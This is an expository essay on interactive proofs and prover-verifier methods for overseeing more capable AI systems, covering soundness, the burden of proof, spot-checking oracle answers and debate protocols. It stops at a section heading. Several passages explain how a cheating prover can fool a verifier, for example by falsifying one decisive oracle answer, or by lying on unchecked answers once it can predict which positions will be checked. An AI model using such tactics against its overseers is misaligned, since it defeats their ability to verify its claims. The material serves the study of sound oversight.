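# Soundness, completeness and the burden of proof in interactive proofs and prover-verifier training

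## Two kinds of error and the question of who must prove what

In an interactive proof, a computer with limited resources, called the verifier, checks the claims of a far more powerful one, called the prover, which it has no reason to trust. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept a claim. The verifier tosses coins as it exchanges messages with the prover, then accepts or rejects. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the standard definition. László Babai independently proposed a closely related model, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which the prover can see the verifier's coin tosses. Both came out of complexity theory and cryptography. AI safety researchers have since used the arrangement as a model for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

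The definition treats the two parties unequally. Even a prover with a true claim must act to win, and if the prover stays silent, the claim fails without the verifier doing anything. Courts have a similar inequality in the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. Whether the resemblance goes beyond the word "proof" depends on the details of both systems, starting with the ways a verifier can err.

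### A claim about two graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other, and non-isomorphic otherwise. For example, with four points A, B, C and D, joining A to each of the others makes a star, while joining A to B, B to C and C to D makes a path. Both graphs have four points and three lines, but they are non-isomorphic because three lines meet at one point of the star and at no point of the path.

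The question is easy to answer for graphs with four points but can be hard for graphs with thousands. When *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) took it up, nobody knew a fast method that worked for all graphs.

Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are non-isomorphic, and the verifier cannot work this out alone. The verifier makes a false acceptance if it accepts the claim when the graphs are the same up to renaming, and a false rejection if it rejects the claim when they differ.

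A prover claiming the opposite, that the graphs are isomorphic, could just send the renaming, and the verifier would check it line by line. The obvious written proof of non-isomorphism lists every possible renaming and shows that each one fails, but a graph with only twenty points has about 2.4 quintillion renamings. Goldreich and his co-authors knew of no short written proof, so they let the verifier ask questions.

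### Completeness and soundness

The protocol has to meet the following definitions. Let V be the verifier, a machine whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim x. The prover has unlimited computing time. Two small numbers, c and s, are upper bounds on the probabilities of the two errors.

- Completeness: there exists a prover P such that, for every true claim x, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P] ≥ 1 − c.
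- Soundness: for every prover P* and every false claim x, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ s.

The probability of false rejection is at most c, and the probability of false acceptance is at most s. Goldwasser and colleagues require both bounds to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the length n of the claim grows. Textbooks often use a bound of one third instead, since repeating the protocol reduces both errors.

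Completeness and soundness differ in which provers they cover. Completeness concerns only the honest prover, which follows the instructions the protocol's designer wrote for it. It guarantees nothing about a prover that is lazy, mistaken or short of time. Soundness concerns every possible prover strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet and those built for one particular verifier and one false claim. It must hold even if the cheating prover knows the verifier's whole program. The verifier does not need to know anything about the prover's program because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it only has to trust the randomness of its own coins.

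The two properties therefore have to be proved differently. To prove completeness, it is enough to describe one prover and show that it succeeds. Soundness requires a proof that covers all provers, which testing cannot provide, because a verifier that has resisted a hundred cheating strategies may fail against the next. Some definitions make soundness easier to prove by restricting the class of provers. In what cryptographers call an argument system, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing time, so fooling the verifier is, as Goldreich and colleagues put it, infeasible but not impossible. A statement of soundness must therefore specify the class of provers it covers.

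The cap on false acceptance holds for any prover, but the cap on false rejection holds only when the prover is honest and able. A protocol with c equal to zero can still often reject true claims if the provers are incompetent.

### The protocol, step by step

The prover claims that the two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are non-isomorphic. One round of the protocol that Goldreich and colleagues describe runs as follows.

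1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G₀ or G₁ accordingly. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
2. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph that H came from.
3. The verifier compares the reply with its coin.

The verifier plays m such rounds, either one after another or all at once, and accepts only if every reply is right. In a round with the star and the path, for example, the coin might pick the star and the random renaming might put C at the centre. The verifier then sends a graph with lines from C to A, B and D. The prover sees three lines meeting at C and answers "star".

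If the two graphs are not isomorphic, H is a renamed copy of exactly one of them. A prover that can test graphs for isomorphism can identify which one in every round, so the verifier always accepts and c is zero.

If the graphs are isomorphic, some renaming π turns G₀ into G₁. Applying a random renaming σ to G₁ is then the same as applying π and then σ to G₀, and that combination is itself a uniformly random renaming. H therefore has the same probability distribution for either coin result. Even a prover with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the coin from H, so the chance that it came up 1 is still exactly one half. An answer of 0 or 1 is right with probability one half, and any other answer is always wrong. Because the coins are independent, the chance of passing all m rounds is at most 2⁻ᵐ. With twenty rounds, the chance of false acceptance is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

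All of this depends on the coin staying secret, because a prover that could see it would repeat the result and win every round, whether the claim was true or false.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same method with numbers. A number y is a square modulo x if y and some z² leave the same remainder when divided by x. To test the claim that y is *not* a square, the verifier secretly picks either a random square z² or z² times y, sends it to the prover, and asks whether it is a square. If y is not a square, a strong prover can tell which kind of number it received, but if y is a square, both kinds are random squares and the prover can only guess.

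In both examples, the prover needs an advantage over the verifier, or the verifier could do without the prover. The advantage can be computing power or extra information. In the graph protocol, the prover can be an ordinary fast computer if it has access to an oracle for graph isomorphism. An oracle is a source of answers that the prover can query but not look inside.

### What a rejection means

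Say the verifier plays its twenty rounds and one reply is wrong. It rejects. Has it learned that the graphs are isomorphic?

If a verifier rejects the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, it can conclude that they are isomorphic if it knows that the prover was honest and able, since such a prover never errs on non-isomorphic graphs. But the set-up assumes that the verifier doesn't know this. A prover that ran out of time, guessed, or lost on purpose could leave the same record. The rejection establishes only that this prover did not prove this claim. To disprove the claim, somebody would have to prove that the graphs are isomorphic.

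In the original definition, Goldwasser and colleagues write that when a claim is false, the prover "is not required to convince B of the contrary", where B is the verifier. Goldreich and colleagues observe that the conditions for accepting and rejecting are not symmetric, so an interactive proof for one kind of claim does not by itself yield one for the opposite kind. Later theorems showed that a protocol for the opposite claim always exists when provers can be arbitrarily powerful, but it is a separate protocol, and a prover must still use it to convince the verifier.

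If the prover sends nothing, the verifier rejects in both protocols. It does not accept that the graphs are different in the protocol for non-isomorphism, or that they are the same in the protocol where the prover sends a renaming. Both rejections can occur for the same two graphs without contradiction, because neither rejection shows whether the graphs are isomorphic.

The choice of protocol thus fixes the burden allocation, which is the rule for which side loses when neither has shown enough. In an interactive proof, the burden lies on the party asserting the claim, and the verifier has no duty to refute it. The default outcome is the decision that stands when nobody shows anything further. In complexity theory, this is only the verifier's output of "reject", and the people who use the protocol decide what follows.

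The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does with rejected claims. For example, a contributor to a chemical database that stores molecules as graphs might claim that a new entry is a different molecule from an old one. If a rejected claim just leaves the new entry in a queue, a false rejection only delays it. If the software treats a rejected claim as showing that the molecules are identical and merges the entries, every false rejection records two different molecules as one. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit false rejections.

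Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, but the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many false claims provers submit. Suppose provers submit a million claims and only a thousand are true. With five rounds, a false claim has up to a 1 in 32 chance of being accepted, so the verifier could accept about 31,000 false claims alongside the thousand true ones. With twenty rounds, the expected number of false acceptances is at most about one.

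### The legal vocabulary

Common-law courts divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the decision-maker remains unconvinced at the end. The standard of proof is separate from both burdens and sets how convinced the decision-maker must be for the party with the burden of persuasion to win. According to the Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, the burden of production may pass between the parties several times in a trial, while the burden of persuasion generally stays with the plaintiff.

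According to *Black's Law Dictionary*, as reproduced in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* (2019), the burden of proof determines who loses when neither side has offered any evidence or when the answer is "simply too difficult to find". A verifier comparing two large graphs can face the same difficulty.

The US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) is a civil example. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged his school district's education plan for him and sought the cost of a private school. The administrative judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents because the burden had moved. The Supreme Court then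 put the burden back on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents. It also remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced, which suggests that the burden of persuasion rarely decides the outcome.

The burden of proof can vary separately from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a US Supreme Court case about overtime pay, the employer already bore the burden, and the parties disagreed only about the standard. The Court chose the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, which requires showing that a fact is more likely true than not. It said that under this standard the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion".

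Criminal courts divide the risk of error very unequally. In *In re Winship* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids a conviction unless every fact necessary to the crime is proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The opinion cites *Davis v. United States*, a murder case in which the trial judge told jurors they had a duty to convict if the evidence on the defendant's sanity was equally balanced. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that equally balanced evidence on sanity must lead to acquittal.

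An acquittal, like a verifier's rejection, is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. *Two Kinds of Acquittals* (2020) explains that in most legal systems a single verdict of "not guilty" covers everything from a high probability of guilt to no remaining doubt of innocence. The paper lists Scotland, Italy and Israel as exceptions with more than one category of acquittal. Scotland's extra verdict was called "not proven". A reform removed it from new trials starting on or after 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*.

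### Why this matters for AI

People who oversee AI systems are increasingly in the verifier's position. They have to judge programs, mathematical proofs or safety analyses that a model may produce and that they could not have produced themselves. For plain computation, *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) surveys an established line of work in which an untrusted machine returns a result together with a proof, and checking the proof should take far less effort than redoing the computation. The check covers only whether the machine carried out the computation it was given, not whether that was the right computation to ask for. Much of what overseers want to know about an AI system, such as whether it is safe to release, has no exact specification to check against. Some claims will therefore stay unchecked, and somebody has to decide whether a system can be released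 while the claim that it is safe remains unchecked.

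## What complexity theory proves about false acceptance and false rejection

In the graph protocol, the verifier never rejects a true claim from an able prover, but a cheating prover can get a false claim accepted with probability up to 2⁻ᵐ. This imbalance is specific to the example, and a designer can make the two error probabilities equal or make either one larger. Whatever their sizes, completeness covers one honest prover while soundness covers every prover, and most of the theorems below follow from that difference.

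### Shrinking both errors by repetition

In a much weaker protocol, the verifier accepts a true claim from the honest prover with probability at least 2/3, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Furer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) uses these numbers in its definition. The verifier can reduce both error probabilities by running the protocol n times with fresh random coins and taking the majority result, with n odd to avoid ties.

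If the claim is true, the expected share of accepting runs is at least 2/3. The majority errs only if the actual share falls below 1/2, which is at least 1/6 short of the expectation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the average of n independent results, each 0 or 1, falls short of its expectation by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Putting in t = 1/6 gives

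Pr[false rejection] ≤ exp(−2n/36) = exp(−n/18).

If the claim is false, the majority errs only if the share of accepting runs exceeds its expectation by at least 1/6, so the probability of false acceptance has the same bound. A cheating prover gains nothing by adapting its play to earlier runs, because the verifier flips new coins in each run and accepts with probability at most 1/3 regardless of the past.

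With 101 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 0.37% for each type of error. This bound is loose, and an exact calculation gives about 0.03%. With 501 runs, the Hoeffding bound is below one in a trillion.

The verifier can also require more than a bare majority. If it accepts only when at least 60 of the 101 runs accept, the chance of false acceptance drops below one in ten million, while the chance of rejecting an honest prover's true claim rises to about 5%. Changing this threshold is like changing the standard of proof in court without shifting the burden of proof.

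Repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote can make the verifier reject true claims more often when the prover falls short of the honest one. If a prover with a true claim convinces the verifier in only 40% of single runs, it wins a majority of 101 runs about 2% of the time, so the rejection rate rises from 60% to about 98%. This is consistent with completeness, which only covers the honest prover.

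### Removing one error completely

Furer and colleagues asked whether either error could be reduced to exactly zero. They thought of the prover as "responsible" for completeness and the verifier for soundness, so a prover with unlimited power should never fail to convince the verifier of a true claim. They also had a practical reason for asking. The usual error bounds assume perfectly random coins, which real computers only imitate, while a guarantee without exceptions holds however poor the coins are.

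Any interactive proof can be rebuilt to have perfect completeness, meaning that the verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover. The construction starts from a protocol in which the prover sees the verifier's coin flips. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser had already shown how to convert any interactive proof to this form, including those that, like the graph protocol, depend on keeping the coin flips secret.

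Suppose the verifier tosses 100 coins in total, and repetition has brought both error rates below 1 in 300. Then for a true claim, fewer than 1 in 300 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible coin sequences lead to rejection.

1. The prover sends 100 "shifts". Each is a list of coin positions to reverse.
2. The two parties play 100 copies of the old protocol side by side. The verifier tosses only one set of coins, and each copy uses those coins with its own shift applied.
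3. The verifier accepts if at least one copy ends in acceptance.

The honest prover needs shifts that work for every possible sequence of coins. If all 100 shifts are chosen at random, the chance that every copy ends in rejection for a given coin sequence is below (1/300)¹⁰⁰. Adding this up over all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, the chance that the shifts fail for at least one of them is at most (1/150)¹⁰⁰. This is far below 1, so some choice of shifts works for every sequence. A prover with unlimited computing time can find it and will always win.

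If the claim is false, a cheating prover can choose any shifts, but the coins in each copy are still uniformly random, so it wins any given copy with probability below 1/300. Its chance of winning at least one of the 100 copies is below 100/300, or one third. The construction therefore removes a small chance of false rejection but makes false acceptance much more likely. To reduce false acceptance, the verifier repeats the whole protocol and accepts only if every repetition accepts. Enough repetitions make the chance of false acceptance as small as desired, and an honest prover's true claim is still never rejected.

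Perfect soundness, where the verifier never accepts a false claim, is much more restrictive. Furer and colleagues proved that only problems in the class NP have interactive proofs with this property. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short written proofs that a verifier can check quickly without using randomness. Graph isomorphism is in NP because a renaming of the vertices that turns one graph into the other is such a proof.

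If a protocol has perfect soundness, a record of one accepting conversation, including the verifier's coin tosses, is a short written proof of the claim. Anyone can replay the record and confirm that the verifier would have sent those messages and accepted. Completeness guarantees that at least one such record exists for a true claim, and perfect soundness guarantees that none exists for a false one, because no prover and no coin tosses could lead to acceptance. The prover could therefore send the record instead of interacting with the verifier.

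A record from the graph protocol proves much less, because twenty correct replies could be twenty lucky guesses. Allowing that small chance of being fooled lets the verifier check claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. So a designer can eliminate false rejections for every problem that has an interactive proof, but can eliminate false acceptances only for problems in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class.

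### Moving the burden to the other side

A rule that puts the burden of proof on one party works only if that party can prove its claim when it is right. In an NP problem, a party that correctly claims the answer is "no" may have no short proof to offer.

A formula built from true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Someone who claims that a formula is satisfiable can prove it by giving such an assignment. Someone who claims that it isn't has to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments of its n variables, and nobody knows how to do this for every formula with a short written proof. Most complexity theorists expect that it can't be done. A proof that they are right would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still publicly open in late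 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on rumours of unpublished AI discoveries.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive protocol that can prove that a formula with n variables has no satisfying assignment. It begins by turning the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The result is a polynomial p that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on the others, so its sum over all assignments counts the satisfying ones. The prover claims that this sum is 0. Both parties calculate modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ.

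1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(z), which it says is the sum of p over all the variables except the first, with z in the first variable's place. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number r₁ and sends it. The prover must now justify the value g₁(r₁) in the same way, with a polynomial in the second variable.
3. They continue until every variable has a random value. The verifier then works out p(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if it matches the prover's last claim.

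If the formula is in fact satisfiable, the true g₁ fails the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so at a random r₁ they almost always differ, and the prover must then justify another false value. The same happens in each later round until the verifier computes the final value and rejects the proof. For 100 variables and degree at most 1,000, the chance of false acceptance is below one in 10²⁵.

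In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE is closed under complement, because a program that answers a question also answers the opposite question if its output is reversed. Since IP equals PSPACE, any question whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs also has them for its "no" answers, so a designer could in principle put the burden of proof on either party.

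In practice, the prover may need an infeasible amount of computing time. In the protocol for unsatisfiable formulas, the obvious way to prepare the first message is to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ values, which would take some 40,000 years at a billion billion additions a second. Putting the burden of proof on a party that needs this long to meet it amounts to deciding against that party.

Less demanding computations have more practical proofs. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a doubly efficient protocol, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time than redoing the computation would take. It covers feasible computations that split well into parallel steps. Reversing the output of such a computation is trivial, so a correct answer has a practical proof whether it is yes or no. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses this protocol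 as a building block for AI oversight.

### Soundness against limited provers

The interactive proofs in Shamir's theorem have statistical soundness, which holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Argument systems guarantee soundness only against provers that run in polynomial time, which is called computational soundness.

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol is the classic example. It relies on a hash function, which compresses long data into a short code. Different data can share a code, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that do. The prover first writes out a long proof in a special format, in which any attempt to prove a false claim has errors in so many places that a few random checks will probably hit one. It hashes the proof piece by piece into a tree and sends the verifier only the short code at the root. The verifier then names a few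 random positions, and the prover reveals the proof's contents there, along with the hashes that link those positions to the root. To change its proof after learning the positions, the prover would have to find two pieces of data with the same code.

The verifier can check any claim in NP with very little computation, but it has to assume that the prover cannot find matching codes. A practical algorithm showing that P equals NP, for instance, would let a prover find them and break the protocol, but it would not affect the graph protocol. An overseer who uses an argument system on a very capable AI model is assuming that the model cannot solve the underlying mathematical problem.

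### Why oracles break the theorems

All of these protocols need a complete description of the computation. In the protocol for formulas, the verifier ends by evaluating the polynomial p at random numbers such as 48,213, even though the original formula's variables only take the values 0 and 1. It can do this because it has access to the formula's structure.

AI oversight often lacks such a description. Chen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write a long legal contract, where a person has to judge whether each passage is right. They treat the person as an oracle that both parties can question. A reviewer can say whether a clause is acceptable, but has no answer for a point partway between two clauses. A theorem "relativizes" if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. Shamir's theorem that IP equals PSPACE doesn't relativize, because the equality fails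 with probability 1 for an oracle whose answers come from random coin tosses.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved the impossibility result that Chen and colleagues build on. They considered computations that take t steps and can query a random oracle. No proof system covers all of these computations if the number of queries its verifier makes grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the proof system uses many rounds of interaction or is only computationally sound.

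For example, suppose a computation asks the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. The number is even, but a prover claims it is odd. The prover picks one question at random, reverses the answer in its own records, and then follows the honest prover's instructions. Its messages are the ones an honest prover would send if the oracle had given the reversed answer, which would make the claim true. The verifier can detect the change only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks 1,000 of the million, it has a 0.1% chance of including the reversed one. A verifier that accepts true claims two thirds of the time will therefore accept this false one more than 66% of the time.

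Debate deals with the problem by adding a second AI system that can point out the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, so they looked for conditions under which a single prover is enough.

### Checking a sample

Their main condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The odd-or-even computation is the least robust possible, because changing any one answer changes its output. By contrast, if a computation reports the majority of 10,000 judgements and only 40% of them are "yes", a prover has to falsify more than 10% of the answers to make the majority look like "yes".

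If a computation is 5%-robust, changing 5% or fewer of the answers to its questions leaves the output unchanged, so a prover with a false claim must answer more than 5% of them wrongly. If the verifier checks n answers at random, the chance that it misses every wrong one is at most 0.95ⁿ. For n = 92 this is about 0.9%, so the verifier finds a wrong answer with at least 99% probability. The number of checks is the same for ten thousand questions as for ten million.

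The prover must not be able to choose its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues use Kilian's method to prevent this in their argument system.

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree built from the list.
2. It proves, using Kilian's protocol, that it knows a list matching the root and that the computation outputs "yes" when it uses the answers on that list.
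3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions, and the prover reveals those entries.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

For ε = 5%, this means 40 checks, which have at most about a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer. Chen and colleagues bound the total probability of false acceptance at one half, and repetition lowers that bound.

Robustness matters here only for soundness. An honest prover lists the oracle's real answers and passes every check, even if the computation is as fragile as the odd-or-even one. If an overseer wrongly believes a computation is robust, the resulting errors are false acceptances. For example, a prover that changes one decisive answer among 10,000 goes undetected in 92 checks more than 99% of the time. In one form of debate, a related condition called stability instead helps the honest side.

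Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers means little. They suggest that designers could create robustness through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works against scattered mistakes but is much weaker against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose one bad clause among 10,000 makes a contract unacceptable, and three reviewers judge each clause. The prover has to falsify only two of 30,000 answers, a smaller share than the one in 10,000 it would need with a single reviewer per clause. The open problems that Chen and colleagues list include how to turn redundancy into a general theory of robustness and which realistic oversight tasks are robust at all.

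The model also makes honest provers more reliable than they would be in practice, because it gives them the oracle's true answer to every question. An AI system would presumably have to predict most of a reviewer's answers, since the aim is to save the reviewer's time. If it predicts wrongly 1% of the time, it will fail at least one of 92 checks about 60% of the time, so a verifier that rejects after a single mismatch will reject many true claims. A verifier that tolerates a few mismatches would reject fewer of them, but it would need more checks to tell an honest prover from a cheating one.

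### Low-degree oracles and the verifier's costs

Chen and colleagues also solve a case that needs no robustness. In this case, the oracle's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, and the parties can ask for its value at any point, including points that don't correspond to an ordinary question.

The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes the questions to the oracle and another, F, that encodes the answers. It proves that the computation outputs "yes" with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle a single question to check that F(u) is the right answer to G(u). One check is enough because the polynomials have low degree, so if F is wrong anywhere, it differs from the correct polynomial at almost every point.

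A standard mathematical extension can put a database into this form, so the method might suit an AI system that draws on a large collection of documents. No such extension is known for human judgement. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

The costs of their four protocols are below, for a computation written as a circuit, which is a network of simple logical operations in which some nodes query the oracle. The input has length n, the circuit makes ℓ queries, and D is the length of its longest chain of operations. In an adaptive computation, queries can depend on earlier answers, and d is the number of levels of such dependence. The number σ sets the error, and the protocols that are sound against any prover accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. The symbol O leaves out constant factors, and Õ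 also leaves out logarithmic ones.

| Computation or oracle | Sound against | Verifier's oracle questions | Verifier's running time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, not adaptive | Any prover | O(σ/ε) | Õ(σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(D) |
| ε-robust, adaptive | Any prover | Õ(σd/ε) | Õ(σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(dD) |
| ε-robust, adaptive | Polynomial-time provers | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1) |
| Low-degree oracle, adaptive | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | Õ(n) | Õ(1) |

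Soundness against any prover requires a good deal of computing time from the verifier, because of the term εℓD. With a million questions, ε at 5% and D at 20, that term is a million. The verifier still asks the oracle very few questions, which may matter more if the oracle is a person and computing time is plentiful. The verifier can also reduce its computing time by asking more questions. A computation that is 5%-robust is also 0.1%-robust, and using the smaller figure cuts the term to 20,000 but requires fifty times as many questions. The argument system for robust computations removes the term but relies on an assumption about hash functions.

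Adaptive computations take more work to verify because one false answer can change all the questions that follow. Without hash functions to commit it to one list of answers, a prover could also choose among several slightly different lists as the protocol went on. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send, at the start, a checksum for each level, which is a short summary of its answers. The checksums are long enough that no two lists close to the same original have the same checksum.

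### Secret samples and signed answers

Later work from the same circle, Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), defines more exactly what spot-checking needs. It requires robustness only when the claim is false, meaning that every route to a false "yes" must contain many wrong answers. If 51% of 10,000 judgements really are "yes", changing a small fraction of the answers could reverse the majority, but the definition doesn't require robustness here because the claim is true and an honest prover can prove it.

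They replace the conversation with a single message, which the prover can update as a computation continues. The verifier holds a secret key that determines which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai also proved that robustness alone isn't enough if the verifier tosses no coins, has no secret, and works from short public parameters. The number of questions such a verifier must ask grows in proportion to the number in the computation, even when the computation only takes a majority of the answers. A prover that can predict which questions the verifier will ask can answer those correctly and lie about the rest, much as a prover that saw the coin could win every round of the graph protocol.

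An oracle that signs its answers removes the need for both secrecy and robustness. The signature is a code that anyone can check but only the signer can produce, so a prover cannot invent or alter an answer. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a verifier can then check even the odd-or-even computation without asking the oracle anything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) independently reached a similar result. The paper suggests that a physician could sign medical judgements and a laboratory its test results. The verifier must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key private. When the signer is a person, signatures also save less labour than they seem to, because that person must still answer every question the computation relies on.

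The verifier needs to know which computation the prover was supposed to carry out, whether it samples answers, checks a polynomial or relies on signatures. For the contract, that computation is a procedure that fixes which questions go to reviewers and how their answers determine the verdict. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where the overseer can't write down such a procedure, which may happen when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

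## Doubly-efficient debate: what each side must show

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. Chen and colleagues point out that this result, unlike Shamir's theorem for a single prover, still holds when all parties can query an oracle.

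The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might therefore have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real AI system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side wins with limited computation. The debate is "doubly" efficient because the judge's work is limited too.

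### The same guarantee for both sides

Debater A argues that the answer to a question x is yes, and debater B argues that it is no. The judge V reads some or all of their messages and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. All three can query an oracle that stands for human judgement. The debaters do this by predicting what a person would say, while the judge asks a real person.

The definition specifies an honest strategy for each of A and B, both with limited running time, and two numbers c and s, where c > 1/2 > s. Here c is a probability of success, whereas in the earlier definition of an interactive proof it was a probability of error.

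- Completeness: if the answer is yes, then for every opponent B′, Pr[V outputs 1 after A debates B′] ≥ c.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, then for every opponent A′, Pr[V outputs 1 after A′ debates B] ≤ s.

The opponents A′ and B′ can have unlimited computing time. Soundness also means that V outputs 0 with probability at least 1 − s, so both soundness and completeness require the side that is right to have an efficient strategy that beats every opponent. Swapping the debaters' names and the judge's outputs turns each condition into the other. A debate protocol for a claim is therefore also a debate protocol for its denial, which isn't true of an interactive proof with one prover. A rejection in a debate is evidence against the claim if the side with the right answer plays honestly and well, whereas a rejection in the graph protocol showed only that this prover had failed.

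With a single prover, the limit on false acceptance held whatever the prover did, but the symmetry of debate makes that limit depend on B following its honest strategy when A is wrong. If B is incompetent or dishonest, the theorem does not limit how often the judge accepts false claims.

For debates without randomness, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write the two conditions as alternating statements of the form "for every move there is a reply", and observe that they are logical complements. In a finite game of this kind, one player always has a winning strategy. The designer must ensure that this player is the one with the right answer and, in doubly-efficient debate, that the strategy takes little enough computation to carry out.

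### One step in a million

The rules of the debate also assign the burden of proof. Suppose answering a question takes a computation of a million steps, some of which require human judgement, and everyone knows the instructions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simplest protocol has three moves.

1. A publishes a transcript of the whole computation, ending in "yes".
2. B names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which the step depends.
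3. The judge checks whether that step follows from those entries, asking a person at most one question. If it does, the judge accepts A's answer, and otherwise the judge rejects it.

In the 2023 protocol, B must always name a step. In the 2026 version, B can instead accept the transcript, which has the same effect as naming a correct step. If A's transcript has no errors whenever its answer is right, there are four cases.

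| A's answer | B's move | Judge's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Silent | None | Correct acceptance |
| Right | Objects to a step | The step is correct | Correct acceptance |
| Wrong | Silent | None | False acceptance |
| Wrong | Objects to a step | The step may be wrong or correct | Correct rejection if it is wrong, false acceptance if it is correct |

When A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because a correct execution would have ended in "no". An honest B runs the computation itself and names the first step where A's transcript differs from its own. B can't win by showing that the final answer looks implausible or that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the only error is at step 400,001 and B names step 400,000, A wins. If B guessed at random, it would find a single error one time in a million.

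B therefore has to locate the error. Once A has published, the default outcome is acceptance, whereas with a single prover it was rejection. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had already stated the same rule for their debates in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020): an argument counts as correct if the other debater cannot show a flaw in it.

This default follows from the definition, because if the judge rejected whenever B was silent, B could defeat every true claim by saying nothing, and completeness would fail. The designer can still choose which side writes out the computation. In the 2026 paper, for example, the debater arguing for "no" writes it out, so the judge answers "no" if the other side is silent.

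A's task is also demanding, because it has to write out every step before B says anything, and a single mistake gives B a winning objection even if A's final answer is right. If A had an independent one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake at each step, about 63% of million-step transcripts would contain at least one. The definition excludes this by assuming an honest A that makes no such mistakes.

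A has more to do when the claim is that a solution exists, such as a plan that meets certain requirements. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, A first proposes the solution and then defends a transcript of the procedure that checks it. B only needs to find an error in the check and doesn't have to show that no other solution would work. If a good plan exists but A fails to find one, the judge rejects a true claim. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an honest A starts with a solution.

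### Reading only the disputed part

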